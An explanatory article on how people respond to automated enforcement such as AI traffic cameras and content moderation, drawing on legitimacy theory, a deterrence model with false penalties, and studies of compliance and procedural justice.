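# Predicting noncompliance and evasion when AI systems enforce rules people see as illegitimate

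## Automated enforcement, noncompliance and legitimacy

Automated enforcement is the use of software to detect rule violations, identify violators, decide cases or apply penalties. Speed cameras are the oldest familiar kind, and they need little more than a sensor and a photograph. Image recognition has since made it possible to automate the enforcement of many more rules. Roadside cameras detect drivers holding phones and passengers without seatbelts, online platforms scan posts for banned material, and some websites estimate a visitor's age from a selfie. A trial in the English West Midlands captured almost 19,000 images of people driving without seatbelts or using phones in two weeks, according to the West Midlands Combined Authority's *“Belt up and switch off” Mayor issues urgent warning* (2026).

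Some people subject to automated enforcement reject it, and their responses vary widely. They may obey but complain, hide what they are doing, appeal, campaign, or cut down enforcement cameras. Predicting which response they will choose depends on distinctions that the term "public backlash" tends to obscure.

### The five steps of enforcement

Enforcement has five steps: detecting a possible violation, identifying who committed it, deciding whether it was a violation, imposing a penalty, and hearing appeals. Software rarely does all five. The table shows how software and people typically divide the steps in three systems, though the details differ between countries and companies.

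| Step | AI traffic camera | Content moderation system | Face-based age check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Software picks out images that seem to show a phone or an unfastened belt | Software scans posts; users also report them | Software estimates the visitor's age from an image of the face |
| Identifying | Software reads the number plate; the vehicle register supplies the owner, who may have to name the driver | The post already carries an account name | Usually nobody does: the check needs an age and no name |
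| Deciding | People review the images that software has flagged | Software decides the bulk of cases; people take many of the harder ones | Software compares the estimate with a threshold |
| Penalising | The agency issues a fine and often demerit points, mostly by automated paperwork | Software removes the post or suspends the account | Software refuses access |
| Hearing appeals | Agency staff, then a court | Company staff, often with software's help | A second check, such as an identity document |

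The human named in the "deciding" row may have a large or small role. Queensland has run AI cameras for phone and seatbelt offences since July 2021, and the Queensland Audit Office's *Report 2* for 2025–26 lists human review of potential offences among the programme's safeguards. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reported that the software cut the number of cases needing that review by 98 per cent. The software settles those cases in the driver's favour, so the reviewers' main remaining task is to catch mistakes against drivers. WhichCar reported that the auditors doubted whether the review was robust enough to ensure fairness before a fine goes out. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026) gives some support for that doubt from elsewhere. The error it describes begins at detection, and becomes a false penalty, meaning a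 penalty on someone who broke no rule, only when the deciding step lets it through.

People, rather than automated systems, tend to make the decision when a rule needs legal interpretation. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026) draws on interviews with practitioners who pursue "dark patterns", website designs that trick or pressure users. Their tools gather evidence, contact businesses and issue reports, but the practitioners held that matching a design to a legal violation always requires a person. People usually decide appeals too. The European Union's Digital Services Act bars most platforms from settling users' complaints by automated means alone.

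Baseball reverses this arrangement. Under the automated ball-strike system, a human umpire calls the pitch, a player may challenge the call, and the software decides the challenge. *Inside Baseball* (2026) treats this as a case where people take part throughout but the algorithm has the final say. It also identifies a deliberate gap between the clear written rule and what the technology enforces. Most earlier legal scholars writing on "perfect enforcement" assumed that a machine would apply a clear rule to the letter, and asked only whether that was desirable.

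### What people do in response

People can respond differently at each step. A driver can hold the phone below the camera's line of sight (detection), obscure the number plate (identification) or dispute the fine (appeal). Similarly, some businesses in the dark-pattern interviews block web traffic from government addresses or write code that is hard for automated tools to parse.

In *willing compliance*, a person follows a rule because they accept a duty to, while in *grudging compliance* they follow it because of the penalty. The two look the same until the enforcer goes away. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, illustrate grudging compliance with a driver who stops talking on a phone as a patrol car comes into view.

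Noncompliance is any failure to follow a rule, and it too takes several forms. An *unknowing violation* is one the person is unaware of, such as speeding after missing the sign where the limit drops. In an *open violation*, the person knows the rule and breaks it without trying to hide, perhaps treating the fine as a price. *Evasion* is breaking the rule while acting to avoid detection, identification or penalty. *Displacement*, which need not break any rule, is a move to a similar behaviour, or to a place, provider or time without enforcement. For example, a driver speeds on the next road over, or a teenager leaves a website that checks ages for one that does not.

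People can also act against the enforcement itself, in two ways. *Contestation* means challenging a penalty or rule through appeals, courts or politics, and *sabotage* means damaging or disabling the system. Even people who always obey the rule may do either. For example, someone who always wears a seatbelt may still want seatbelt cameras removed.

*Why Drivers Resist AI-Enabled Technological Enforcement* (Yeh, Harry and colleagues, 2026) uses the broad categories of active resistance, passive defiance and instrumental avoidance. A finer scheme is useful because enforcement records include unknowing and open violations but not successful evasion or displacement. Fines may fall after a camera goes up because drivers are obeying the rule, because they have learned where the camera is, or because they have changed route.

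These categories are also harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest. Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) surveyed 1,168 Australian drivers for *How visibility and alerts shape speed enforcement legitimacy* and found that 61 per cent had used technology that reveals the location of traffic cameras, such as Google Maps or Waze. In earlier interview research that they cite, some drivers said the alerts helped them to regulate their speed more often, while others felt free to speed because they believed they would always know where the cameras were. The number of people who use alert apps is therefore a poor measure of how many evade enforcement.

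### Perceived legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a rule, rule-maker or enforcer is entitled to obedience, whether or not they are right. *Beyond Procedural Justice* (Bottoms and Tankebe, 2012) illustrates the gap between belief and moral justification with an imaginary state whose majority enthusiastically passes a law to exterminate a minority of one per cent. If legitimacy depended only on what a society accepts, that law would be legitimate. Bottoms and Tankebe, both criminologists, find this conclusion unacceptable and argue that social science cannot leave the moral question aside altogether. Predicting behaviour, though, depends on what people believe, because they act on their beliefs even when those are mistaken, so widespread evasion does not show whether a rule is good.

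Most research on the belief that an authority is legitimate builds on the psychologist Tom Tyler's 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, which argued that people comply more because they see the authorities as legitimate than because they fear punishment. Sunshine and Tyler (2003), in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support for Policing*, define legitimacy as a property of an authority that leads people to feel it is entitled to deference and obedience, and add that this feeling does not rest simply on the authority's power to reward or coerce. It amounts to a felt obligation to obey a rule whatever the penalty, which a formal model of the decision to comply can include alongside the size of the fine and the chance of detection.

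Tyler traces the feeling largely to procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority makes decisions and treats people, as distinct from the outcome. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, describe four parts:

- *Voice* is the chance to tell one's side before the authority decides. It also covers a say in making the policy in the first place.
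- *Neutrality* means deciding on the facts and on consistently applied rules, free of personal bias. Openness about how the decision came about adds to the impression.
- *Respect* means courtesy, dignity and regard for people's rights.
- *Trustworthy motives* are a matter of inference: people look for signs that the authority sincerely wants what is best for them.

Voice and neutrality concern how a decision is made, while respect and motives concern how the person is treated. The theory developed around courtrooms and police stops, and it takes experiments to establish whether fair treatment in those settings makes people obey. The theory only partly fits traffic cameras. A camera can apply one standard to every car, but the driver typically has no chance to speak until the notice arrives, and there is no officer whose manner or motives the driver could judge.

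Justice Tankebe objects that a sense of obligation may have little to do with legitimacy. People may tell a surveyor that they ought to obey because they are afraid, because they have weighed the consequences, or because they see no alternative. Bottoms and Tankebe call the last of these "dull compulsion", a phrase from prison research. Powerless people may think that somebody has to be in charge and that the present authorities keep basic services running, yet grant them no moral authority. These reasons are hard to separate in surveys. One European survey asked people how far it was their duty to back police decisions even when they disagreed with them. Bottoms and Tankebe point out that respondents who say it is their duty may mean a moral duty, a legal one, or simply that they have to.

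Tyler's definition of legitimacy already excludes bare coercion, so the objection weakens the measurements more than the concept. It still matters for automated enforcement. A driver who pays every camera fine promptly might think the system is legitimate or might only think it is inescapable. If the driver only thinks it is inescapable, an easy and reliable way to evade the camera should end the obedience.

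Tankebe's alternative measures legitimacy by its contents. In Tankebe (2013), in *Viewing Things Differently*, data from London supported four dimensions, with felt obligation kept separate as something that legitimacy helps to produce. Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios, who adapted the model to speed cameras, count obligation as a fifth. In their version the dimensions are:

- *lawfulness*: the use of legal power fits rules already established in society;
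- *procedural fairness*: the process that leads to the decision is fair;
- *distributive fairness*: people get the outcomes they deserve, and those outcomes fall fairly across different groups;
- *effectiveness*: the enforcement achieves what it is for, such as safer roads;
- *obligation to obey*: people feel that following the law is the right thing to do.

When a legitimacy score includes obligation as a fifth component, fear or resignation can raise the score, which is the confusion Tankebe set out to remove. The wording of individual questions also needs checking. The speed-camera survey measured lawfulness by agreement that "the speeding law represents the moral values of people like me", which sounds closer to shared values than to legality.

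### Rejecting the rule, the rule-maker or the machine

A person who calls a fine from a camera illegitimate may be objecting to the rule, the body that made it, or the machine that enforces it. These objections lead to different behaviour.

Seatbelt laws provide a clear example of rejecting the rule itself. Tyler and Mentovich observe that a committed anti-paternalist may regard any law that protects people from themselves as illegitimate, however severe the risk. Someone with that view objects to enforcement by a camera for the same reason as enforcement by a police officer. Better image recognition doesn't remove that objection, and may strengthen it by catching more people. The likely responses are evasion or displacement wherever they are easy, and support for repeal.

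The clearest example in this literature of people rejecting the body behind the rules comes from West Belfast in the 1980s and early 1990s. Nationalist residents rejected the police force, the Royal Ulster Constabulary, which they saw as the creation of a quasi-colonial power and as biased against their community. Yet Bottoms and Tankebe note that residents frequently reported burglaries to it for insurance purposes and trusted it to deal with them professionally. They objected to who held power over them, not to the rule against burglary. An online counterpart would be a user who thinks harassment is wrong but denies that a private company should decide what counts as harassment. Such people are likely to follow the rules they already believe in and to use the authority when it suits them. They have the least reason to follow rules that rest on the authority's word alone, and because they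 object to everything the authority does, their defiance of one rule may extend to others.

People can reject automated enforcement and still accept the rule being enforced. In late November 2026, the day before four fixed AI cameras were due to start issuing fines and demerit points, Perth's Seatbelt Advocacy Group condemned them as "robo-debt on wheels", according to 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026). Robodebt was an automated Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, and the complaint against the cameras was likewise that they penalise innocent people. This objection gives people no reason to stop wearing seatbelts. They would more naturally contest fines, campaign against the cameras or, in extreme cases, damage them. The objection should weaken if the errors stop or an officer takes over the decision. When a machine departs from the written rule, as with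 baseball's strike zone, people can even object to the machine because they support the rule.

The way the machine operates can affect how people judge it, even when everything else stays the same. Hidden and visible speed cameras enforce the same limits, but the Australian drivers rated the outcomes from visible cameras as fairer (2.78 against 2.50 on a four-point scale) and the cameras themselves as much more effective (4.50 against 2.86 on a seven-point scale).

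People often hold these objections together. Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite research from 2008 in which drivers thought speed cameras unfair, even though cameras can be more consistent than police officers. The drivers believed that some speed limits were unfair and that cameras take no account of a driver's circumstances. A roadside officer could consider those circumstances but would still be enforcing the same limits. Asking drivers only whether cameras are fair doesn't separate the two objections, so their answers give no basis for predicting what they would do if officers replaced the cameras.

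## How one person weighs penalty, detection and duty

The usual economic model of rule-breaking treats it as a gamble in which a person weighs a benefit against a penalty that may never come. Becker (1974) gave the model its standard form in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968 and covers tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery and murder. In this model, people offend when they expect to gain more from the offence than from other uses of their time and money. The number of offences a person commits depends on the probability of conviction, the size of the punishment, and a third variable that covers all other influences, including legal income and willingness to break the law. Becker remarks that more "law-abidingness", due for instance to education, would reduce offending. The model therefore included duty from the beginning, but only as one of the influences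 grouped in the third variable.

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to income tax in 1972, in a model that Sandmo restates in *An Evasive Topic*. A taxpayer decides how much income to leave off the return. Each hidden pound saves tax at the rate *t*, but if the authorities find it, the taxpayer pays a higher penalty rate, θ, on it instead. If the probability of detection is *p*, the expected cost of hiding a pound is *p*θ, so it is worth hiding some income whenever *t* > *p*θ. Risk aversion limits how much a person hides but does not change that condition, because the risk on the first hidden pound is tiny.

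The condition seems to predict far too much evasion. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, everyone whose chance of detection is below one half should hide some income, and realistic audit rates are well under one in ten. Sandmo points out that in most Western countries employers report wages directly to the tax authority, so detection is practically certain for a typical employee whatever the audit rate. People may also overestimate the chance of an audit. Some are held back by conscience, which one extension of the model represents as a "conscience tax" on underreporting. The gain from evasion then has to exceed the sum of this tax and the expected penalty.

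Another extension adds the shame of exposure. Sandmo treats shame and conscience as having similar effects on whether a person evades at all, but they should respond differently to enforcement. People feel this shame only if they are caught, so it works like a larger fine and deters less as the chance of detection falls, whereas a bad conscience doesn't depend on detection.

### The compliance condition

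These pieces fit into one inequality for a person who must either obey a rule or break it. It has five terms:

- *b* is the benefit of breaking the rule, such as the time a driver saves by speeding;
- *p* is the chance that a violator receives the penalty;
- *q* is the chance of a false penalty for someone who obeys;
- *F* is the fine;
- *m* is the felt obligation to obey, in money terms: the largest benefit the person would turn down even if they were certain of getting away with it.

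Breaking the rule brings *b*, less an expected fine of *pF*, less the *m* that it costs the person to go against their own sense of duty. Obeying brings only an expected fine of *qF*. The person complies when obeying is at least as good, that is, when −*qF* ≥ *b* − *pF* − *m*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*b* ≤ (*p* − *q*)*F* + *m*

The right-hand side is the largest temptation the person will resist. Its first term is deterrence and its second is duty. Both probabilities are the person's own beliefs about a single occasion, such as one trip past a camera. The condition also assumes that a one-in-twenty chance of losing 200 weighs exactly as much as a certain loss of 10, though few people are quite so indifferent to risk.

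Suppose the fine is 200, there are no false penalties, and the benefit of violating is spread evenly across people from 0 to 200. The share who comply is then the right-hand side divided by 200, capped at 100 per cent.

| Chance that a violator is penalised | Expected fine | Compliance when *m* = 40 | Compliance when *m* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 25% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 180 | 100% | 90% |

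In the top row, where enforcement is weak, the expected fine alone stops only people who would gain 10 or less by breaking the rule. A sense of duty worth 40 raises that limit to 50, so losing it would cut compliance by four-fifths. In the bottom row, where enforcement is strong, the fine alone produces nine-tenths of the compliance, so losing the sense of duty would cut it by only a tenth. Perceived legitimacy therefore matters most where detection is weak.

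Some of these results depend on the assumption that benefits are spread evenly. Duty adds the same 20 percentage points to compliance at every detection rate up to 0.8, and adds less above that because too few violators remain. Real benefits tend to cluster. Fastening a seatbelt is almost no trouble for most drivers, so even a small expected fine or a small sense of duty should be enough to make them comply, and the remaining violators will be people with unusually strong reasons. The table also assumes that people can't change *p*. Someone could move from the bottom row to the top one by buying a tool that defeats detection.

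### Why false penalties weaken deterrence

A fine deters because it makes breaking the rule worse than obeying it. False penalties weaken that deterrent by making obeying worse too. With *p* at 0.9 and no sense of duty, compliance in the example falls from 90 per cent to 80 when *q* rises from zero to 0.1, and to 70 when *q* reaches 0.2. If *p* and *q* are both 0.05, the fine deters nobody, since people are equally likely to be fined whether they obey or not. Compliance then depends on duty alone, and a duty worth 40 keeps it at 20 per cent.

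False penalties also make a higher fine less useful than better detection. When *q* is zero, raising the fine by 10% has the same effect as raising the chance of detection by 10%. When *q* is above zero, the higher fine also applies to innocent people who are penalized by mistake, while better detection affects only violators. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think the probability of punishment matters more than its severity, and shows that in a model without false penalties this implies that offenders enjoy risk. With false penalties, people who are indifferent to risk would also respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity.

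In an accurate system, however, the direct effect is small, even if many of the fines are wrong. Suppose 100,000 drivers pass a camera and 1,000 of them are breaking the rule. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.001, the camera produces 900 correct fines and 99 false ones, so about one fine in ten goes to an innocent driver. Yet (*p* − *q*) falls only from 0.9 to 0.899, which reduces the deterrent effect of a 200 fine by 0.20. Newspapers and appeal statistics report the share of fines that are wrong, which is usually much larger than *q*. Larger damage would have to come through people's beliefs, if they overestimate how common false penalties are, or through *m*, if false penalties reduce their trust in the enforcer.

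Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested the basic prediction with a theft game at the University of Milan–Bicocca. Each student started with €10 and could take €10 from another participant. The fine was also €10, and fined thieves kept what they had taken. When every thief paid the fine and no honest player did, 29.2 per cent of students stole. The share was 81.3 per cent when half the thieves escaped the fine, and 86.5 per cent when every thief paid it but so did half the honest players. In a second study, each of 144 students faced only one version of the game, and theft rates differed more between the two kinds of error. When thieves might escape, 75.0 per cent stole, compared with 91.7 per cent when honest players might be fined.

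Risk aversion explains why the two errors had unequal effects, although the formula treats them as equal. An honest player who is wrongly fined loses their only €10, while a thief who escapes gains a second €10, which most people value less. Rizzolli and Stanca tested this by changing the starting sums so that the temptation was equal in utility as well as in money, and the difference disappeared. They had also suspected that punishing the innocent would do extra harm by undermining the rule as a guide to conduct, but found no sign of it. This finding offers little reassurance to a real enforcer, because players in an anonymous game have no continuing relationship with the authority that fines them.

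In both versions with errors, stealing could never leave a student with less money than staying honest. Still, between 13 and 19 per cent of choices in the first study were honest, and only something like *m* can explain them.

Only some false penalties belong in *q*. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, separates mistakes about the act from mistakes about identity, using speeding as an example. If a device overstates a driver's speed, the innocent driver runs a risk that obeying was supposed to remove, and the formula holds. If software misreads another car's number plate, a driver may receive that car's fine whether or not they were speeding, so the risk cancels out when they compare obeying with speeding. Lando considers several indirect ways that punishing the wrong person might still affect deterrence, finds that some strengthen it and others weaken it, and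 judges most of them negligible.

Even mistakes about what a person did can increase compliance when people have more than two options. A driver who distrusts the speed camera can drive well below the limit as a precaution. Lando, drawing on earlier work on legal uncertainty, considers this overshooting more likely than the opposite, unless measurement is so poor that slowing down hardly affects the reading. The same reasoning suggests that users of a platform with an erratic filter might avoid a whole subject rather than post on it carefully. They would then be giving up posts that the rule allows, and a count of violations would not show that loss. A passenger whom a camera wrongly records as unbelted has no similar precaution available, because someone already wearing a seatbelt correctly cannot comply any further.

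### Does automated detection change behaviour?

If the model is right, a machine that raises *p* should reduce violations even if nobody's opinion of the rule changes. The best evidence from roads comes from a city of about 13 million people in southern China. *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety*, by Cheng, Dong and Pang, followed 1,564 intersections there from 2014 to 2016, while the police were installing two kinds of camera. Conventional cameras took photographs when triggered by a sensor under the road, and could detect only red-light running and wrong-way driving. Advanced cameras recorded video continuously and used machine learning to detect up to thirty kinds of violation.

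Because the cameras went up at different times, the researchers could compare each intersection before and after installation with others that had no camera yet. Accidents within 100 metres fell by an average of 8.3 per cent after an advanced camera was installed, and the fall lasted. Conventional cameras had no significant effect on total accidents, but they reduced accidents from the two violations they could detect by about 5 per cent, close to the reduction advanced cameras achieved for the same two. Neither kind affected accidents due to drunk driving or driving without a licence, which cameras can't detect. Drivers seem to have mainly avoided the violations that had become detectable, much as the model predicts, rather than become more careful in general.

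Drivers also responded to what they believed the cameras could do. At intersections with only a conventional camera, accidents linked to the wider list of violations fell by about 8.5 per cent after the city put an advanced camera 100 to 300 metres away, although this estimate is less certain than the main one. The two kinds of camera looked alike, and Cheng and colleagues infer that drivers had learned from fines what the new ones could do and assumed the old ones could do the same. An enforcer can benefit from this mistake until drivers can tell the cameras apart, and apps that list camera locations and types would presumably let them do so.

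The main measure is accidents, which most violations never cause. Cheng and colleagues also found that penalty points and fines fell near advanced cameras, but their records covered only violations connected with accidents. They looked for displacement and found no significant change in accidents 100 to 300 metres from the cameras. This rules out drivers making up for lost time just down the road, but not drivers choosing another route across the city. The researchers did not ask drivers what they thought of the cameras or the traffic laws, so the study shows that raising *p* works but not whether *m* changed.

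Online, the penalty is often the loss of a post. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments by adult users in the United States in the summer of 2022. One of the three authors worked for Meta, which owns Facebook. Meta's software scored each comment for how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. The software hid a comment from the default view if its score passed one threshold, and deleted it and warned the commenter if the score passed a higher one.

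The researchers used regression discontinuity, comparing comments that fell just short of a threshold with those that just passed it. Such comments are nearly identical, so a difference in what happens next is probably due to the intervention. Because user reports and other systems also led to deletions, crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion without making it certain. To correct for this, the researchers divided the jump in later behaviour by the jump in the chance of deletion.

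In the week after Facebook deleted a comment, first-time offenders had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted than people just below the threshold, who averaged 0.23, so deletion roughly halved the rate. First-time offenders also wrote fewer comments overall. After 28 days, the effect on their total commenting was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the reduction in rule-breaking remained. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, showed reductions of similar size.

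Within the thread where the comment had been posted, the effect of deletion depended on the thread's length. In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, deletion prevented about 0.9 later violations, compared with an average of 1.5 in similar threads just below the threshold. Deletion had no significant effect in longer threads. The reduction in short threads held when the researchers excluded the original author. Deterrence is unlikely to explain that part, because Facebook gave other users no sign that a comment had been removed. More likely, no quarrel started because they had no comment to react to. Deletion also left short threads with far fewer comments overall, which accounts for some of the reduction in violations.

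Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues caution that hiding might work better at a different threshold. A simpler explanation, consistent with the model, is that only deletion came with a warning, so commenters may not have noticed that their comments were hidden and would then have had no reason to revise their estimate of *p*.

These results are good evidence that automated penalties change what people post, but they may overstate compliance. The study counted a violation when Facebook hid or deleted something, so a user who learned to make the same threat in words the software missed would appear to have stopped breaking the rules.

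### When control reduces the sense of duty

So far *m* has stayed fixed while the enforcer changed *p* and *F*. If people resent being watched or fined, *m* may fall as enforcement increases, an effect economists call crowding out. In the earlier example, suppose a new camera raises the chance of a fine from 0.05 to 0.15, which increases deterrence by 20. If the camera also halves a duty worth 40, the two changes cancel and compliance stays at 25 per cent. If it destroys the duty, compliance drops to 15 per cent, and the chance of a fine would have to reach 0.25 to make up for the loss. On this calculation, a system that detects nine violations in ten would raise compliance even if resentment destroyed the duty, but one that detects few could lower it.

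The best-known laboratory evidence that control can reduce voluntary cooperation is Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's 2006 experiment, "The Hidden Costs of Control". One player, the agent, had 120 units and chose how many to give to another, the principal, who received two units per unit given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either impose a minimum transfer or leave the agent free. With a minimum of 5 units, agents gave about 12 on average when the principal imposed it and about 25 when the principal did not. With a minimum of 10, the averages were about 17.5 and 23. At 20 the gap almost closed, because the requirement made up for most of the lost goodwill. Many agents said they had taken the minimum as a sign of distrust.

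Later attempts to repeat the experiment have mostly failed to reproduce its results. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, reran the version with the minimum of 10 and described the replication as unsuccessful. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the two weaker versions three times, with 364 participants. Their results largely conflicted with the original, and the hidden costs they found were mostly small.

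The same participants also answered Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire about how motivated they would feel in various imaginary work situations, and their answers did resemble the original ones. In a further experiment, Ploner and colleagues paid everybody a flat fee, so that generosity cost nothing, and the hidden costs of control then clearly outweighed its benefits. People may therefore sincerely resent control but be unwilling to give up much money to act on it. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask drivers or workers how they would react to a new monitoring system.

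Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) studied penalties outside the laboratory. They followed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks and recorded how many parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six centres introduced a 10-shekel fine for arriving more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level. It stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in week 17.

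Staff would almost certainly notice a late parent, so the fine should have raised deterrence by almost 10 shekels. More parents came late, so something else that deterred them must have fallen by more than that. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and once there was a fine they saw the extra time as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Before the fine, parents did not know what the centre might do to someone who was always late, and the fine showed them that the worst consequence was a small charge. The first explanation is a fall in *m* and the second is a fall in the *F* that parents had imagined, and either could last after the fine was removed.

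The Haifa fine put a price on something that had been a matter of courtesy, whereas speed cameras and phone-detection cameras made drivers more likely to pay fines that already existed. Where drivers can lose their licence through demerit points, the penalty is also hard to treat as a fee, because it gets much worse with repetition. The Haifa result is a closer guide to a workplace where software starts docking pay for lateness that a manager used to handle by speaking to the employee, particularly if the deduction is small.

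## Whether fair treatment by human authorities makes people obey

Procedural justice theory claims that an authority can raise *m*, the felt obligation to obey, by treating people fairly. According to the theory, fair treatment leads people to see the authority as legitimate, which makes them feel that they ought to obey it, and so they break fewer rules. The theory also holds that the fairness of the procedure matters more than whether people like the outcome, so a driver who is treated fairly can become more willing to obey even after being fined.

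Fair treatment can make people obey only if they notice it, a step that summaries often skip. Police chiefs can change how officers behave, but they can't directly change how drivers perceive that behavior. Most of the evidence comes from surveys about police, courts, prisons and tax offices, and it starts from how fairly people think they are treated.

### How strong the links are

*Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) pooled 196 correlations from 64 studies with about 112,000 participants. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

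| Link | All studies | Studies that followed people over time |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Perceived fairness and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

People who think the police are fair usually think they are legitimate too. Part of that correlation probably arises because questionnaires tend to measure both beliefs with questions about whether the police are trustworthy. Perceived legitimacy is much more weakly correlated with compliance. Correlations of 0.14 and 0.23 mean that differences in perceived legitimacy account for about 2 and 5 per cent of the differences in compliance. Walters and Bolger found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the 0.23 to 0.19.

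They then separated the indirect effect of perceived fairness on compliance, which runs through legitimacy, from any direct effect. In the studies that followed people over time, the direct effect was indistinguishable from zero (−0.007). This is consistent with the theory, which expects fairness to work through legitimacy. Fairness did predict legitimacy (0.32), and legitimacy predicted compliance (0.22). Multiplying these coefficients gives an indirect effect of about 0.07, so a person whose perception of fairness is one standard deviation higher should be about 0.07 standard deviations more compliant. If half of a population obeys a rule, a shift of that size would lead roughly three more people in every hundred to obey it.

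That estimate is rough. Only 12 of the 95 samples followed people over time, and only five of those measured all three variables. About half of the samples linking legitimacy to compliance come from the European Social Survey, which measured compliance by asking people whether they had exaggerated insurance claims or bought stolen goods in the past five years. Opinions of the police probably don't have much influence on insurance fraud. The links look stronger when the questions are about traffic. Legitimacy correlated 0.35 with compliance among 816 Scottish drivers and 0.37 among 1,182 Dutch traffic offenders. But both studies measured compliance by asking drivers what they intended to do, in the same survey that asked for their opinions.

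Official records show a weaker link between fair treatment and obedience. One of the pooled studies followed 1,169 Dutch prisoners for 18 months after release. Those who thought prison staff had treated them fairly were slightly less likely to be reconvicted (a correlation of 0.06).

### The dispute over cause and effect

Even a strong correlation would not show that fairness produces obedience. In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that researchers had not ruled out other explanations, such as reverse causation. Trinkner (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, summarises their point that people who already consider the police legitimate may judge an encounter as fairer, and that law-abiding people may see the police as both fairer and more legitimate.

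Walters studied about 1,100 young men with long records of delinquency. Their belief in the legitimacy of the authorities at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but perceived fairness at 18 did not predict belief in legitimacy at 19. Belief in legitimacy also predicted later offending, while perceived fairness did not. Walters suspects that legitimacy scales mostly measure a settled attitude to authority, which would predict offending whether or not any officer's conduct had shaped it.

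The other explanation is confounding, where a third factor drives both beliefs and behaviour. Nagin and Telep (2020) argue in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* that people form their views of the police over a lifetime, through family, community, culture and history, so one polite traffic stop adds little. A neighbourhood with a long history of police abuse could easily have low trust and high crime without either causing the other.

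Tyler replied that experiments and other causal studies from several fields together justify going ahead with reform. Tyler also took the criticism to be mainly about method, a complaint that no randomised trial had shown that fair policing reduces crime. Nagin and Telep reject that reading. They say they doubt the effect itself, and would expect a few encounters to have little effect even in a perfect trial. They still favour fair policing, which they consider valuable whatever it does to crime.

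Nagin and Telep doubt that fair treatment reduces theft or violence, partly because almost everyone already accepts that those acts are wrong, whoever enforces the law. This argument applies less to the rules that machines tend to enforce. People accept a 50 km/h limit or an age check less firmly, so the enforcer's standing could matter more. It could also matter less, since people who approve of a punished act tend to think worse of the punisher, according to *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*.

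### Trials with police officers

Randomised trials deal with reverse causation and confounding by assigning fair treatment at random. In the best-known trial, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned 60 police roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland, each involving 300 to 400 drivers, to a normal or a procedurally just version. In the just version, officers explained that they had chosen drivers at random, talked about deaths and injuries on the road, invited questions, and thanked the driver. Drivers in the just version reported more satisfaction and compliance, and more of them said their views on drinking and driving had changed.

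These results are encouraging, but they rest on drivers' answers to a questionnaire that fewer than one in six returned. The officers' script also mixed fair treatment with persuasion, so a driver who had just heard how many people drunk drivers kill might change their mind about drinking and driving without thinking any better of the police.

In a Scottish version of the trial, officers were to give drivers a similar message and a leaflet during a Christmas road-safety campaign, but poor communication within the police led to misunderstandings about what to do. The intervention did not improve trust or legitimacy, and its effects were the opposite of those intended. In Turkey, officers gave fair treatment to some of 458 drivers stopped for speeding. Those drivers thought better of the encounter but no better of the traffic police in general, which is what Nagin and Telep would expect.

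The Scottish survey did help with Tankebe's objection that people may report a duty to obey when they merely feel powerless. It asked drivers separately about a moral duty to obey and about having no choice, and the answers formed two distinct attitudes. Drivers who thought the police had treated them fairly felt a stronger moral duty, which went with a greater intention to obey traffic law. The sense of having no choice hardly varied with treatment. Surveys can therefore measure something close to *m* if they ask explicitly about moral duty.

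People may also fail to notice fair treatment, or interpret it differently from researchers. Terpstra (2021) compared observers' records of Dutch police behaviour with the perceptions of 218 citizens and found no evidence that fairer behaviour made people feel more fairly treated.

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports the most demanding test so far. The researchers selected 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and randomly assigned half to officers who had taken a 40-hour course in procedural justice. Officers on the other streets received half a day of training in standard tactics. The trial ran for nine months in each city. Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts.

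The course led officers to give people more chance to speak, show them more respect, and be disrespectful much less often. Trained officers also made over 60 per cent fewer arrests. Fewer residents of their streets thought the police harassed people or used too much force. Recorded crime was 14 per cent lower than on the comparison streets, after allowing for earlier differences. But residents did not rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate, either on their own street or across the city.

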